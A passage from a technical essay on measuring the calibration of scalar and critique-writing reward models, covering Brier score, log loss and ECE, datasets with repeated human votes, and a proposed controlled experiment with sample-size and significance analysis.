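| Qwen3-235B | Ranks all four answers at once | 69.8% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Scores each answer alone | 58.1% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ranks all four answers at once | 67.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Scores each answer alone | 52.5% | 42.3% |

The two large models are more accurate when they rank all the answers together and more consistent when they score them separately. This trade-off is between two ways of prompting a general-purpose model, so it doesn't show that training a reward model to write makes its judgements less stable.

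Consistency can also move in the opposite direction from calibration. Suppose people are evenly split between two answers, and a model gives answer A 51% under one wording and 49% under another. Its ranking has reversed, but each prediction is off by only one point. A model that always gives 99.9% to the longer answer would be perfectly consistent and badly calibrated. The accuracy formula has a similar problem because it counts equal scores as an error. That may be why one small generative model that scored answers separately got only 43.8%, worse than guessing.

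### Why nearly certain labels hide sharpening

Suppose a share $q$ of the labels for some kind of pair favour answer A, and the reward model gives A a probability of $p$. Compared with predicting $q$, this adds exactly $(p-q)^2$ to the expected Brier score. For a model that has sharpened its prediction to 99.9%, the extra cost is:

| True share for A | Extra Brier score | Extra log loss |
|---|---|---|
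| 98% | 0.0004 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.010 | 0.37 |
| 70% | 0.089 | 1.46 |
| 60% | 0.159 | 2.09 |

When 98% of the labels favour A, a calibrated model should already predict close to 100%, so sharpening that prediction to 100% barely worsens its Brier score. On a pair that splits 60–40, predicting 100% worsens the score about 400 times as much. A badly sharpened model could therefore get a good Brier score on a benchmark made up of clear cases.

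The exception is pairs that the model gets wrong. If it assigns 99.9% confidence to every verdict and 95% of them are correct, its Brier score is 0.050, barely worse than the 0.048 it would get by always stating 95%. If only 70% are correct, its score is 0.30, compared with 0.21 for always stating 70%. Hard benchmarks whose labels are certain can therefore reveal overconfidence, as JudgeBench did for CAMEL, if researchers record the probabilities.

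*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) measured the ECE of reward models on RewardBench, an accuracy benchmark, and found that it fell as the training labels became noisier. Noisy labels probably teach a model to leave smaller gaps between rewards, which makes it less overconfident. A lower ECE can therefore come from worse training data, so it is a poor reason by itself to prefer one reward model to another.

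When a model is right, correctness benchmarks also don't show whether its certainty is justified or comes from sharpening. Reasoning can settle a maths problem, so certainty may be justified there, but it can't settle a difference in taste.

### Pairs that divide people

PPE already has suitable pairs. Its human-preference set contains 16,038 comparisons with votes from 6,120 people writing in more than 121 languages. These votes are hard to predict. Even the best judge in the study, an ensemble of language models, matched only 68.6% of them, excluding ties.

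One vote per pair is enough to test calibration. If a calibrated reward model gives one answer a 70% chance of being preferred in each of 1,000 pairs, about 700 of the votes should go to that answer, even though nobody knows how people would split on any particular pair. PPE could therefore measure calibration without new labels by computing a Brier score and log loss on the individual votes.

Unlike single votes, repeated votes on the same pair can be used to estimate how well any model could do. If a share $q$ of people prefer A, even a perfect prediction has an expected squared error of $q(1-q)$. Two randomly chosen people disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, so the lowest achievable Brier score is half the rate at which two annotators disagree. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, the lowest achievable score is 0.15. A reward model with a score of 0.21 could then improve by at most 0.06,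 through better calibration or better resolution.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which combines several reward models so that their votes match the split among annotators, lists three data sets with repeated human judgements:

| Data set | Pairs | Average annotators per pair |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 |
| Reddit TL;DR (summaries of posts) | 3,217 | 7.56 |

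MT-Bench also has repeated judgements, but it is small. Li and colleagues count 160 prompts per model in the chatbot study, and some comparisons have only one vote. HelpSteer3 had three to five annotators per pair, but its published labels leave out much of the annotators' disagreement.

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) uses MultiPref for a suitable test. It sorts pairs by annotator agreement into clear preferences, agreed ties and real disagreements, then compares how strongly reward models favour one answer in each group. A calibrated model should be confident on clear preferences and close to 50% on agreed ties.

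Sorting pairs by their votes and then scoring predictions against the same votes can make a calibrated model look underconfident. Four annotators can all choose A by chance even when many other people would choose B. If all population splits were equally likely beforehand, we would expect about 83% of people to prefer A after a 4–0 vote. A model that predicted 83% for such pairs would be calibrated, but the four votes would show 100% support for A. Researchers can avoid this problem by using some of the votes to sort the pairs and a different vote to score the predictions.

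### A decisive experiment

Existing comparisons between scalar and generative reward models usually change several things at once. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for instance, the successful generative model started from a different language model than the scalar one. A decisive experiment would start from a single language model that can already reason and train four versions on the same data:

| Version | Writes a critique? | Training signal |
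|---|---|---|
| Scalar | No | Bradley–Terry loss |
| Direct verdict | No | Log loss on the verdict token |
| Critique with a likelihood loss | Yes | Log-probability of the voter's choice after the critique |
| Critique with a right-or-wrong reward | Yes | 1 if the verdict matches the vote, 0 otherwise |

Comparing the scalar and direct-verdict versions shows the effect of giving the judgement through the language-modelling head, and comparing the direct verdict with the likelihood-trained critique shows the effect of writing a critique. The two critique versions should use the same prompts, number of samples and number of training steps, so that any difference between them comes from the reward.

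The likelihood version favours calibrated probabilities for the same reason that the Bradley–Terry loss does. Training should adjust both the critiques and the verdict token to make the voter's choice more probable. A reward model can't avoid the penalty for a bad prediction by choosing an easier answer, as a question-answering model can, because the voter has already chosen the outcome used to score it.

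Researchers should use individual votes, not majorities, as training labels and keep the contested pairs that are usually filtered out. MultiPref would supply roughly 37,700 votes on 9,413 pairs, which could be split into about 6,400 for training, 1,000 for validation (choosing settings and fitting temperatures), and 2,000 for testing. Pairs that share a prompt should stay in the same part. All four versions should use whichever settings give the lowest log loss on the validation pairs, because choosing settings by accuracy for some versions and by calibration for others would decide the result in advance.

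Matching compute is harder, since a critique can take 900 tokens and a direct verdict takes only one. Making more passes over the same data would cause the versions that use less compute to overfit. It would be better to train several copies of each of them and average the probabilities. The experiment should also include a comparison in which every version sees each training pair the same number of times.

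Every version, along with the untrained starting model where it can give verdicts, should then go through the same tests:

- accuracy, Brier score, log loss, ECE and resolution, before and after temperature scaling
- for the critique versions, both the single-critique probability and the average over 32 critiques
- for versions that read both answers together, each answer order separately and the average of the two

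To get the single-critique figures, researchers should score each of the 32 probabilities separately and then average the scores. Averaging the probabilities first would give the score for the averaged probability instead. Researchers should count a missing verdict as 50% and report how often this happens. They should also randomize which answer is labeled A, since always putting the winner first distorts the ECE.

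The same models could judge PPE's votes, the Reddit summaries and JudgeBench to test whether the results hold outside the training distribution. The first two test calibration to human preferences on unfamiliar material, and JudgeBench tests confidence about which answer is correct. The temperature should stay at the value fitted on the MultiPref validation pairs, since refitting it would hide a failure to transfer.

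### How many pairs are enough?

In a group of $n$ pairs with a predicted probability of $p$, the observed frequency has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a calibrated reward model assigns 70% confidence to each of 200 preference pairs, its accuracy on them has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. It could easily score 65% or 75%, so a five-point gap between confidence and accuracy would be weak evidence of miscalibration. Detecting such a gap 80% of the time, at the 5% significance level, takes about 660 pairs at that confidence.

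Collecting more votes on the same pairs helps less than collecting votes on new ones. Suppose the true shares in a 70% group vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 20 points. Four votes on each of 200 pairs give a standard error of 2.0 points, while one vote on each of 800 pairs gives 1.6 points. *Judging with Confidence*, by Li and colleagues, made a similar choice in its training data, where the same budget paid for ten annotations on each of 5,000 prompts or one on each of 50,000. One sensible compromise for testing calibration is a large set with single votes plus a smaller set with several votes per pair to estimate the lowest achievable Brier score.

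Small samples also inflate ECE, because it adds up absolute gaps, which keeps chance gaps from cancelling. With ten bins of 200 pairs each, all with probabilities around 70%, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.026. With 50 pairs per bin, it would be about 0.05. Researchers can find the baseline for each model by simulating outcomes from its probabilities many times and computing the ECE each time. If the simulations usually give 0.026, an observed ECE of 0.03 is unremarkable.

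Brier scores allow a more sensitive comparison, because two reward models can judge the same pairs and we can take the difference between their squared errors on each pair. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average over 2,000 pairs has a standard error of about 0.0045, so the experiment could detect a gap in Brier score of roughly 0.01.

Zang and colleagues use a sign-flip test in *Reward Auditor* to check whether changes such as typos lower a reward model's confidence in the preferred answer. Their check doesn't measure calibration, because it treats any loss of confidence as damage, even in a model that was overconfident before. The same test would work for comparing two models. A program would randomly reverse the signs of the differences between the models on each pair, repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the average came out at least as large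 as the real one. Pairs with the same prompt aren't independent, and MultiPref has only about 5,300 prompts, so such pairs should flip together.

These tests account only for chance in the choice of pairs. Training the same version with a different random seed can also change the result, so each version needs several runs. And with so many combinations of metric, data set and answer order, some differences will look significant by chance. Zang and colleagues adjust their results for this, and the experiment should include the same adjustment or a main comparison chosen in advance.

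### What each result would mean

A natural main comparison is between each critique version and the direct verdict, using the Brier score and log loss after temperature scaling. Call a version's probabilities "good" if neither score is worse than the direct verdict's by more than a margin fixed in advance (0.01 for the Brier score, say), and "poor" otherwise. Assuming that the critique versions are more accurate, the main patterns are:

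| Right-or-wrong reward, one critique | Right-or-wrong reward, averaged | Likelihood loss, averaged | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | No conflict |
| Poor | Good | Good | A fault of reading only |
| Poor | Poor | Good | A fault of the reward |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | A real conflict |

In the second row, the model has information about how uncertain the preference is, but a single critique doesn't show it. Sampling more critiques or training the model to state its confidence would address this. In the third row, the right-or-wrong reward has damaged the critiques themselves. Changing the reward fixes the problem while still letting the model write critiques.

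The fourth row would be the strongest evidence that writing itself harms calibration, because even a loss that favours true probabilities would have failed to preserve them. Researchers should first check the log loss on the training pairs. If it is low there but high on new pairs, the likelihood version has overfitted, and more data or less training might help. They should also save the model at several points during training and plot accuracy against log loss. In a real trade-off, accuracy would keep rising as log loss got worse, and no saved version would have both the best accuracy and the best log loss.

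Comparing scores before and after temperature scaling shows how hard a calibration fault is to repair. If the probabilities are poor before scaling and good afterwards, the model was overconfident by a similar factor on most pairs, and a few hundred labels can correct it. If they stay poor and resolution has fallen, the model has stopped distinguishing doubtful pairs from clear ones, and temperature scaling can't fix that.

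The critique versions may also be no more accurate. On RM-Bench's chat pairs, the generative models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* at best matched the scalar ones. If critiques don't help to predict human votes either, poor calibration would be a disadvantage of writing them, with no gain in accuracy to offset it. That is a reason to include JudgeBench, where reasoning is more likely to raise accuracy, and to report the results for taste and correctness separately.
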